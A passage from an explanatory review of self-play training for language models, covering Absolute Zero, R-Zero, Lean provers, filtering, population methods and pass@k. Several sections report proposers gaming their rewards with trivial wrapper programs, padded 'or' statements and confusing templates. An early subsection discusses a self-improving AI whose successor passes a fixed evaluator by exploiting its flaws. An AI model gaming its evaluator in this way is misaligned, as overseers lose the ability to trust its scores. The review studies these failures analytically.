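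The comparison with KataGo has limits. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a starting question that at least one of five models got wrong in testing, so their results probably overstate how often models fail at easy questions. They also did not train an opponent to look for failures, so a model's true worst case may be lower than 86 per cent. Language models learn mostly from human text, so their failures are not evidence that self-play causes such gaps.

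### Building a successor with hidden flaws

Rare errors add up when a system works for long stretches without checks. If each step has a 97 per cent chance of being right and one mistake ruins the result, fifty steps succeed only 22 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts and checking can fix random errors but work less well on consistent ones. If an AI system builds a successor and a copy of itself checks the work, both may miss the same flaw, as two copies of KataGo did with rings. The successor could then score higher on ordinary tests and still have the flaw.

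Such a flaw need not stop progress. KataGo kept getting stronger at ordinary Go for years while it misjudged rings of stones, because few opponents exploited the mistake. A flaw matters more when something is searching for it, as training can do. A successor trained to satisfy a fixed evaluator is in the same position as the adversary that trained against a frozen KataGo. Its score may rise because it has become more skilled, or only because it has found a flaw in the evaluator.

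A self-improving system could look for its own flaws before each new generation, but this would take computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Other methods may need less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations where an agent fails, without training an adversary. For improvement to compound, the computing power needed to find flaws would have to fall as systems get better, or at least grow more slowly than the gains. The Go experiments don't test this, because the adversary's learning method was designed by people and did not improve along with KataGo.

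## Why does self-play stall in language models?

AlphaGo Zero kept improving through 40 days of self-play. When researchers gave language models similar training, with problems in place of opponents, the models often improved quickly and then levelled off or got worse. Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, established this approach. Researchers experimenting with similar systems have since found several separate causes of the stalling and fixed some of them.

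### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model as both proposer and solver. The problems concern short Python programs. Each one starts from a program, an input and the output that the program produces from that input, and the solver has to work out a missing part:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
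- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short hint, and writes a program that must also work on examples it has not seen.

A round of training has five steps.

1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes new ones that should differ from them. The only example it receives at the very start is a program that returns its input unchanged.
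2. A computer runs each new program. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs, and it records the output of the others as the correct answer.
3. The model attempts each problem several times. The proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, but it is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.
4. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.
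5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles at once.

Running the program determines which answers are right, just as the rules of Go determine who wins. Unlike Go, Python allows an enormous range of problems, and the proposer chooses among them.

Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. A version specialised in code, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests similar to the training problems, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones were still improving.

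Training the proposer added surprisingly little. In a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, the full method, which trains both proposer and solver, raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver, the model still reached 45.4, about four fifths of the full gain. Starting with a collection of human-written programming problems improved coding performance at first, but that run levelled off at roughly the same level as the run without them.

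### R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the computer that checks the answers. It used two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, which took turns. The proposer wrote mathematics problems, and the solver's most common answer to each problem counted as correct.

1. The proposer trains for five steps. The solver answers each new problem ten times, and *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, less a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, a problem on which five answers agree earns 1, one on which eight agree earns 0.4, and one on which all ten agree earns nothing.
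2. The proposer then writes 8,000 problems without further training. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.
3. The solver trains on these problems for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches the earlier majority answer.

Huang and colleagues repeated this cycle four times with models of three sizes and averaged their scores on seven mathematics tests.

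| Adjustable numbers | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The main result is that the largest model gained about 6.5 points in three rounds. It gained 5.5 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. If each gain had made the next one easier, the gains would have grown. All three models still ended well above where they began.

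Majority answers also became less reliable as the problems got harder. Huang and colleagues compared them with the answers of GPT-4o, a separate model from OpenAI, and found that 79 per cent were right in the first round and 63 per cent in the third. In a second check, with Google's Gemini, the share of correct answers for the largest model fell from 71 per cent in the first round to 42 per cent in the fourth. By then the solver was earning rewards for the wrong answer on more than half of its problems.

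Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers explain the whole decline. The share of correct answers fell at nearly the same rate for all three model sizes, yet the smallest model started to decline when 71 per cent of the answers were still right, while the largest kept improving until only 49 per cent were. They suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its own biases. A simpler explanation also fits their figures: larger models may be able to train on a higher share of wrong answers before they get worse.

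The decline was faster when one model played both roles. That version peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 after the fourth, when only 34 per cent of its majority answers were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it doesn't reward confident mistakes, because it checks answers by running the program.

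### Problems that earn a reward and teach nothing

Both systems reward the proposer when the solver succeeds only some of the time, but a problem can meet that condition without being worth learning from. Zhao and colleagues saw a mild case of this in a version of Absolute Zero that they later dropped. To make problems harder, they required about half of the new programs to use older ones. The model often wrote a program that only returned the result of an older one, which satisfied the requirement but added no difficulty.

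Bailey and colleagues found a more serious case by training for much longer. They collected 3,323 problems written in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The problems range from school to undergraduate level, and software had translated most of them from problems people wrote. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained on Lean, served as solver, proposer and "guide". In each round, the solver tried every problem eight times. For each problem still unsolved, the proposer wrote a simpler one that might help, and the solver tried that too.

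The guide scores the proposer's problems and does not learn during self-play. It gives up to five points for relevance to the unsolved problem, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduces the total to zero, which leaves the proposer with no reward. Suppose a new problem may be useful (three points) and has a fairly simple conclusion (one point), but includes an assumption it doesn't need. It gets four points out of eight, or 0.5. If two of the solver's eight attempts succeed, the difficulty score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

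Bailey and colleagues then ran the same system without the guide. The proposer drifted towards long statements made of parts joined by "or". These eventually made up more than 80 per cent of its problems, compared with less than 10 per cent of the original 3,323, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so the solver has to prove only one part, but it must first find one it can prove. That is probably hard enough to cause some failures, which is all the proposer needs. The unguided proposer produced many more solvable problems than the guided one, but its solver proved fewer of the original problems.

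The difference in results was small. Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved so far and extended it to estimate where each run would level off. The estimate was 67.1 per cent with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data typically moved the estimate by about 1.1 points, so the curves alone are weak evidence that the guide helped. The guided run was also ahead at every stage, which is better evidence.

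The unsolved problems seem to have mattered more than the guide. When the proposer wrote problems without the guide and without seeing an unsolved problem, the solver did no better than under plain reinforcement learning on the 3,323 problems. Showing the proposer an unsolved problem each time was enough to produce most of the improvement. This fix therefore depends on a supply of worthwhile problems from outside the loop, and here most of those problems came from people.

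Bailey and colleagues also tried leaving the proposer untrained so that it couldn't learn to game its reward. This beat plain reinforcement learning but did worse than both versions with a trained proposer. The solver gradually mastered the kinds of problem that the frozen proposer could write, so fewer and fewer of them helped it learn. Absolute Zero performed only slightly worse when its proposer was untrained, but its proposer and solver share one network, so the proposer still changed as the solver learned.

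With the guide, self-play had an estimated ceiling 7 per cent higher than plain reinforcement learning. Plain reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the problems in 4 million attempts, and self-play solved almost 10 per cent of these after 8 million. The comparison is biased towards self-play, because it had more attempts and because Bailey and colleagues chose problems that plain reinforcement learning had failed on. A second run of plain reinforcement learning would probably have solved a few of them too. Still, self-play made steady progress on them from the start, which is hard to attribute to luck. These results don't settle whether the original model could have solved them with enough tries.

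The trained model also solved more problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is almost a hundred times its size. But the larger model's score counts the problems it solved in four attempts (pass@4), while the smaller model's total counts every problem it solved during 200 rounds of training, or about 1,600 attempts at each problem. The comparison shows that a small model can solve many of the problems in a fixed set with enough practice, but not that it had become the better prover.

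### A solver that always gives the same answer

The proposer learns only if the solver's results vary. Suppose the solver has a one-in-four chance of proving a theorem and its eight attempts are independent. All eight will fail only about 10 per cent of the time, so the proposer will usually get a reward that reflects the difficulty. If the solver instead writes the same proof every time, the eight attempts either all succeed or all fail. The proposer gets zero in both cases, so its reward doesn't distinguish a problem that was far too easy from one that was impossible.

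Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, because it keeps making successful answers more likely until the alternatives almost disappear. Researchers measure this variation with entropy. Bailey and colleagues first trained the solver with CISPO, a method that scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. Entropy fell fast, and the solver's success rate on most problems ended up at either 0 or 100 per cent. The proposer stopped learning, and the solver's estimated ceiling was essentially the same as with CISPO without self-play.

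Bailey and colleagues fixed this by training the solver only on correct proofs, and only for problems that it solves in at most half of its attempts, so that it stops reinforcing answers it already gives reliably. With this rule and a working proposer, entropy stayed stable. Without a proposer, entropy still declined, though more slowly than under CISPO, which suggests that the stream of new problems helps keep the solver's answers varied. They say that a method like CISPO might also work with a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving away from the original model, similar to the penalty in DeepNash, but they did not test either.

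R-Zero's formula has the same weakness. If all ten answers to a problem are the same, *p* is 1 and the proposer gets no reward, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Bad problems in the training pool

Most attempts to stop these failures change the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of problems to train on matters more. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs it had written itself, much as in Absolute Zero's deduction problems. A filter admitted only programs that ran without error and gave the same output twice.

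The researchers tested different rewards with and without this filter. The solver's reward depended either on the program's real output or on agreement, the share of its 16 answers that matched. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged by either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. They repeated every run in a toy language with 15 operations, in which each accepted program produces exactly one whole number.

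| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Python accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

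Before training, the model scored about 14 per cent on Python and 53 per cent on the toy language. All three combinations of rewards worked on Python with the filter, but without it all four ended close to zero, far below where the model had started.

Agreement fails as a reward because it doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. Suppose 12 of the solver's 16 answers give the same wrong output and the other four give the right one. Each wrong answer receives a reward of 12/16, or 0.75, and each right answer receives 0.25, so training makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 answers agree on the error, each receives the full reward of 1. Training relies on differences between answers to the same problem, so it can't correct the error when there are none. In the unfiltered Python runs, the solver reached this state within about 200 steps, with nearly full rewards and almost no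 correct answers.

Under an agreement reward, bad problems earned high rewards and so did a lot of damage. According to Pu and colleagues, agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, so these earned the most. With the filter on, agreement and accuracy stayed close, even though the solver never saw a correct answer.

Without the filter, judging the solver by the real output did not help on Python either. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects such as changes to stored data. The solver can't reliably predict these outputs, so a reward for predicting them carries little information. In the toy language, which can't express such programs, solvers judged by the real output stayed near their starting score without the filter, and only those judged by agreement collapsed.

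The toy-language test had 150 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the falls to 38 and 18 per cent are too large for that. These results narrow the claim that filtering matters more than the reward. Training needs problems with one definite answer. Python needs the filter to get them, because only the toy language is designed so that every problem has one.

The experiment also helps explain why R-Zero stalls. R-Zero rewards agreement among answers and can't check them by running a program. Its filter removes problems on which the answers agree too much or too little, but it can't detect a nonsensical problem or a wrong answer that gets five votes out of ten.

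Among the unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, the solver collapsed sooner when the proposer was judged by the real output than when it was judged by its own claims. Pu and colleagues think a better-informed proposer writes cleaner programs, which lead the solver to settle on a shared answer faster. Both runs ended near zero, so the way the proposer was judged affected only how fast the solver collapsed.

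#### How much the filter can leak

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the rejected programs through, scoring the solver by agreement and the proposer by its own claims. When they let 5 per cent through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new problems fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent. Accuracy on new problems was still 65.1 per cent when they let 20 per cent through, but dropped to 0.4 per cent when they let 40 per cent through.

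The collapse was hard to see on a broader test that also included easier and less closely related problems. At a 40 per cent leak, the model scored 32.9 per cent on this test, slightly above its starting score of 31.3, and it fell below that score only at a leak of 70 per cent. A developer who watched only this average would have thought training was going well after the model had lost almost all of the skill it was practising.

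These thresholds are rough. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let it leak 5 per cent. The model kept pace with one trained on a strict filter throughout until step 400, but by step 450 it had dropped to 42 per cent, against 67 per cent for the other model. The same leak from the start had caused almost no visible harm, so either the timing matters or results vary a lot from run to run.

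#### A filter prevents collapse but not a plateau

Even with the strictest filter, the model stagnated after about step 440. It learned fast for about the first 160 steps, while the proposer was still supplying new problems, and then more slowly, mostly by practising on problems already in the pool. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's problems were usable.

Loosening the filter did not solve the shortage of usable problems. Their share stayed flat for leaks of up to 20 per cent and rose only in runs where the solver had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the shortage arose because the proposer had nearly run out of new problems at the right difficulty for the solver. They suggest occasionally adding outside problems, which would bring back some of the human input that self-play was meant to replace.

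### More data with nothing more to learn

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. A model can write endless new problems that teach it nothing new. The paper argues that self-play keeps working only if the "learnable information" in its training data rises from round to round.

The idea comes from data compression. A million copies of the digit 7 contain almost nothing to learn because a very short rule describes them all, and a million random digits contain nothing to learn because no rule describes them. Useful data lies in between, with patterns that take some effort to find and then help to predict the rest. An encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, and how much a learner can find in data likewise depends on its size and on how much computation it may use.

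To make this exact, Liu and colleagues look for the model *P* that gives the shortest total description of the data *X*, among all models within a limit on size and computation. The total has two parts:

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first part is the length of the model, which reflects the patterns it has to contain. The second is the average number of extra bits needed to specify whatever the model fails to predict. For the best such model, the first part measures learnable information, called "epiplexity", and the second measures what still looks like noise. Problems that are too easy contain little of either, while problems that are too hard contain a lot of apparent noise but little learnable information.

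Nobody can find the best model directly, so Liu and colleagues estimate its length by training a language model on the data. For each word or symbol, they measure how much the model's prediction error falls between first seeing it and the end of training, then add up these drops. If the model first gives a word a probability of 1/8 and later 1/2, the error falls from 3 bits to 1, so the word adds 2 bits to the total.

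They applied this measure to the kinds of problems used in Absolute Zero. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable information, and induction problems contained far more of it than the other two kinds. Compounding improvement needs better models to produce better training data, so this result is encouraging. But the stronger proposers were different models that people had trained, not later versions of one model improving by self-play. When Liu and colleagues followed a model through several rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated instead of rising. The solver got worse, and the proposer's problems became repetitive.

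The finding fits the other evidence, but it is weaker as a causal explanation. The experiments were small. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have not yet widely tested the measure, and that some learnable information may be useless for the task. The long "or" statements in the Lean experiment may be an example, because a solver could learn their patterns without getting better at mathematics. The requirement also looks stricter than necessary, because a model could improve steadily if every round supplied the same amount of new and useful structure.

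Liu and colleagues propose three changes. The proposer and the verifier should improve along with the solver. The model should get more parameters or more computing time as the data becomes richer. The system should also look for outside information, such as documents relevant to the solver's recent mistakes. Each is a plausible response to one of the observed failures, but their experiments measured the problem and did not test a system with all three changes.

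### How long the repairs have lasted

The repairs differ a good deal in how long anyone has tested them.

| What goes wrong | Repair | Longest test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes useless problems | Unsolved target problems and a guide | More than 230 rounds | No collapse; gains slow towards an estimated 67% |
| Solver stops varying its answers | Training only on problems it usually fails or solves half the time | The same run | Entropy stays stable |
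| Ambiguous or broken programs enter training | Running each program twice | Up to 700 steps | No collapse; plateau after about step 440 |
| Majority answers become wrong | None in R-Zero itself | Four rounds, or 60 solver steps | Decline in the fourth round |
| Data contains too little to learn | Three proposals | No test of all three together | Unknown |

Rounds and steps are different units, so run lengths are easier to compare by the number of answers generated. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, the solver trained on 128 answers per step, or about 90,000 in 700 steps. The Lean run generated about 8 million attempts, so its repairs have held up over about 90 times as many. R-Zero's decline appeared after only 60 steps. A method that looks stable after 60 steps may not have run long enough to fail, and Bailey and colleagues say that they saw the drift towards useless problems only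 because they trained for longer than earlier projects.

Wrong majority answers are the problem furthest from a solution. *R-Zero*'s follow-up, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), keeps the same loop but gives the proposer a few human-written examples and trains the solver on problems of middling difficulty from both human and machine-made sets. Human examples can keep the problems sensible, but they don't show whether the solver's majority answer to a new problem is right. Other researchers have tried to keep the proposer's problems more varied, which addresses repetition more directly than wrong answers.

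The successful repairs all rely on something the loop did not produce itself. Python runs programs to determine their outputs, and Lean checks whether proofs are valid. People wrote most of the Lean solver's target problems. Bailey and colleagues also designed the guide's marking scheme, after a long trial run in which they repeatedly read the proposer's problems, identified faults and told the guide to mark them down.

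That scheme stays fixed while the solver improves. Bailey and colleagues expect it to become inadequate for the hardest problems, because a strong solver may need different practice from a weak one. They suggest training the guide on the history of the run, so that it learns to give high scores to the kinds of problem that were soon followed by a proof of the original target. Nobody has yet shown that training the guide this way would keep the solver improving for longer.

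## Does diversity keep language-model self-play going?

Language-model self-play stalls partly because the proposer settles on a narrow range of problems. One possible remedy is to train against a varied population instead of a single partner, as some game-playing systems do. Researchers have tried this with language models, and have also tried to get a single proposer to produce more varied problems.

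### Four proposers and four solvers

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) replaced Absolute Zero's single model with four proposers and four solvers. Eight separate 7-billion-parameter models would need a lot of memory, so the proposers and solvers share one frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each has its own adapter, a small set of extra adjustable numbers that changes how the shared model behaves.

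The members work on the same three kinds of Python problem as in Absolute Zero, and a computer still runs the programs to check the answers. Each training step has four parts:

1. The system pairs each proposer with a solver, favouring pairs with similar skill ratings because one-sided matches teach little. AlphaStar chose opponents in a similar way. A proposer's rating rises when its partner fails more often than expected.
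2. The proposer writes a batch of 72 problems, and its partner tries each valid one eight times.
3. The proposer earns its reward by much the same rule as in Absolute Zero, but from its partner's success rate instead of its own.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all eight adapters.

Every ten steps, the system also replaces the lowest-ranked proposer and the lowest-ranked solver with altered copies or mixtures of stronger adapters. Making a replacement takes seconds, but in a separate test the new adapters needed 10 to 20 training steps to catch up with the adapters they were made from. A promising new adapter could therefore be removed before it had caught up.

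For comparison, the researchers trained a single adapter in both roles. It soon solved nearly all its own problems, and its programs became shorter and simpler. By step 100 it had written a program that only multiplied a number by three. The population's programs kept getting longer and more complex over 200 steps and covered a growing range of structures.

Some of this contrast comes from how the researchers made the comparison. They chose the multiplication program as the single agent's most trivial problem, but compared it with a population program of median complexity. They also calculated coverage differently for the two systems, and four proposers write more problems than one. The opposite trends in complexity are better evidence.

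### Separate roles or larger numbers?

The paper's main text reports large gains. The population averaged 27.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a test of recent competitive-programming problems, while the single agent scored 17.3. The population also scored higher on MATH-500, by 69.8 to 59.4, and on average over seven mathematics tests, by 38.2 to 34.1, even though its members trained only on Python problems.

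The paper's appendix gives different figures, with a smaller gap in mathematics.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Mathematics average | Average of all ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 14.3 | 55.0 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Single agent | 16.5 | 65.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| Solver from one pair | 17.3 | 73.8 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Four solvers, average | 27.4 | 70.0 | 39.8 | 45.5 |

Each of the single agent's scores in the main text is one standard deviation from the corresponding average in the appendix, as it would be if the appendix averaged two runs and the main text reported one of them. If so, the other run averaged about 40 in mathematics, slightly above the population. The population's gain in mathematics is therefore uncertain, but its gain on LiveCodeBench is large in both sets of figures.

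One proposer and one solver did about as well overall as four of each. Leaving out LiveCodeBench, the single pair's solver averaged 48.5 on the other nine tests, compared with 47.5 for the four solvers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from separating the roles, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues also believe. R-Zero supports this, since its scores fell faster when one model played both roles. The extra proposers and solvers may explain the larger group's higher LiveCodeBench score, but all eight came from one run, so a second run might not repeat it.

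The comparison also gave the population more computation. Each adapter received as much training as the single agent, so the population generated eight times as many answers and made eight times as many updates. Training took only 31 per cent longer because the adapters share most of the calculation. A fairer test would give the single agent the same total amount of training, perhaps as eight separate runs or larger batches, since more training steps alone might not help an agent that already writes trivial problems.

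### Arms race or cycle?

The solvers' success rates rose and fell throughout training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret this as an arms race, in which proposers find harder problems and solvers then catch up. But the same pattern would appear if the proposers kept returning to a few kinds of problem and the solvers forgot each kind while they practised another. Skill ratings can't show which explanation is right, because a solver's rating depends on the current proposers.

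The held-out tests rule out a pure cycle, since the trained solvers scored well above the original model. But those scores come from the end of training, so they don't show whether the later swings brought any further improvement. Testing later solvers on problems that earlier proposers wrote would check this more directly, as AlphaStar's developers did when they tested agents against past versions.

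Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind in *R-Diverse*, a modified version of R-Zero. They took 200 problems from each of five rounds and tested the solver from every round on all of them. On the first round's problems, the solver scored 55.0 per cent after one round and 60.5 per cent after five, so it had not forgotten them. The problems also became harder, as the first-round solver scored only 41.0 per cent on those from the fifth round. This looks like progress, though GPT-4o supplied the reference answers, and some of them may be wrong.

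### Repetition in disguise

R-Zero penalises the proposer for writing similar problems in the same batch, but Li and colleagues found two kinds of repetition that this penalty doesn't prevent. The proposer can reuse problems from earlier rounds. It can also change a problem's wording but keep its method. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same equations as one about cars and wheels.

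GPT-4o checked whether each new problem was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71 to 84 per cent, even as the penalty for repetition fell.

R-Diverse keeps a record of past problems and compares the skills they require. One model writes a short Python program that solves each problem, with generic names in place of chickens or cars. Another turns the program into a list of numbers, so that similar methods get similar lists. The proposer then loses

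½ max(0, *m* − 0.5) + ½ max(0, *a* − 0.25)

where *m* is the new problem's similarity to its closest match in the record and *a* is its average similarity to the whole record. If *m* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, half of the most that a problem can earn for being at the right difficulty. Old problems also make up 30 per cent of the solver's training set, which helps prevent forgetting.

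A 4-billion-parameter model started at 42.6 on seven mathematics tests. Training with R-Zero raised its score to 49.1 after three rounds, but the score fell to 42.9 after five. With R-Diverse, the model reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. Removing the record and the practice on old problems from R-Diverse lowered the final score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of skills lowered it by 2.1.

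R-Diverse kept the loop going for longer, but its gains slowed from 8.1 points in the first three rounds to 1.9 in the next two. GPT-4o still classified 53 per cent of the problems in the final round as repeats. The solver still learns from majority answers, and the five rounds amount to only 75 solver training steps.

### Taking words away from the proposer

A proposer working in ordinary language can earn its reward with a template that merely confuses the solver, whereas the rules of Go make it hard to create a difficult position without playing well. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) gives such templates as the likely reason that proposers become repetitive, and suggests limiting the words proposers can use.

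The method hides a random 15 or 25 per cent of the proposer's vocabulary, except symbols needed for formatting. The hidden words change with every batch, so the proposer can't rely on one template or a fixed set of substitutes.

In a five-round test on R-Zero, the variety of problem types stopped growing after the second round when no words were hidden, though standard measures of overlapping wording hardly changed.

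| Size of both models | Full vocabulary | 15% hidden | 25% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

These are average scores on six mathematics tests. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.9 before training, so ordinary self-play had added only half a point. Hiding 25 per cent of the vocabulary added another 4.4 points, mostly on competition problems, but it made the smaller model worse. Hiding words also lowered the average by 1.4 points when the larger model wrote problems for the smaller one.

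Dineen and colleagues then tested the problems outside the loop. They took the final-round problems whose answers another model confirmed and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. The model averaged 41.3 across seven tests when trained on the restricted proposer's problems, compared with 38.2 when trained on the ordinary proposer's. This is good evidence that the restriction improved the problems themselves.

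Hiding words did not make the proposer's answers reliable. The share of correct answers fell from 56–81 per cent in the first round to about 32–39 per cent in the last, with or without hidden words.

### Evolving programs with a language model

Other projects leave the language model unchanged and use it to write competing programs. In the game Core War, programs share a simulated computer's memory, and each is written to crash the others. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly rewrite such programs and kept the versions that did best.

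The first experiment evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones, but on average each beat or tied only 27.9 per cent. A group of programs can therefore do well against most opponents even when its average member does well against only a minority of them.

In the full method, each round produces a program that competes against all the previous winners. Over 96 runs, the winners became better on average against human-written programs they had not faced before, though more slowly in later rounds. Training against up to ten past winners instead of only the latest reduced the number of three-way cycles by 77 per cent. Older opponents brought the same benefit in game populations.

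Diversity also helped within each round. The search sorted programs into behavioural types by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and kept the best program of each type. When it kept only one program overall, it did worse, especially in later rounds.

Programs from separate runs nevertheless became more alike in how they performed, though not in their code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits. The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. The runs may have converged on a good general strategy for Core War, but they also all used the same language model and scoring rule. A search that needs variety to make progress can therefore still produce runs that become more alike.

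Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, tested more directly whether variety produces better players. Their main game, Car Tag, has a fast pursuer that turns slowly and a slower evader that can turn instantly. GPT-4o wrote the strategies as code. One version of the method kept improving a single strategy for each side, another looked only for new strategies, and a third built a varied collection of strong strategies. A fourth version rewrote strategies without seeing any results.

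The third version scored best on a combined measure of quality and variety. But the differences between the versions' best players were not statistically significant, and even the version without feedback produced strong pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had already learned good strategies from textbooks and public code. In a second, text-based game, the version without feedback did much worse, so search can help when the model doesn't already have a good solution.

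### Members of one base model

Copies of a language model can also become predictable when they talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. They call these regions attractors.

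When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each model had debated itself. On a scale from 0 (a model ended where it would have with its own copy) to 1 (it ended where its partner would have), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. A mixed group can therefore lose some of its variety through interaction, with some members changing much more than others. The debates involved no training, so they don't show that models would also become more alike during self-play.

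PopuLoRA's members share a more basic limit because they all start from the same frozen model. If that model lacks an idea needed for a certain kind of problem, all four proposers are unlikely to propose such problems, and all four solvers are likely to fail any that appear. When they all fail, the proposer earns nothing and the solvers have no successful attempt to learn from. Mixing adapters can combine skills that members already have, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that new behaviour has to come from further training. In a system that trusts majority answers, extra members with the same misconception would only make a wrong answer look more certain.

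Members built on different base models might fill some of one another's gaps. Dineen and colleagues found little benefit from pairing an 8-billion-parameter proposer with a 4-billion-parameter solver. Without hidden words, the solver averaged 38.8, compared with 38.3 when both models had 4 billion parameters. But both sizes belong to the Qwen3 family, so they probably share many gaps. Models from different developers could give a different result.

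## Does self-play teach a language model anything new, and does it transfer?

Self-play has raised language models' test scores, sometimes in subjects they never practised, such as mathematics in PopuLoRA's case. A higher score can mean that a model now solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that it now reliably gives a correct answer it used to give occasionally. The difference matters for self-improvement because training that only makes existing answers more reliable can't improve the model further once they are all reliable.

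### Counting attempts with pass@k

Researchers tell these apart by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before training) solves the first in 40 per cent of its attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second.

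| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model looks twice as good as the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but with a hundred attempts the base model solves almost every problem and the trained model still solves half.

### The sharpening argument

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had more attempts, usually tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead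 of its trained version at 128 attempts.

With enough attempts, a model might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

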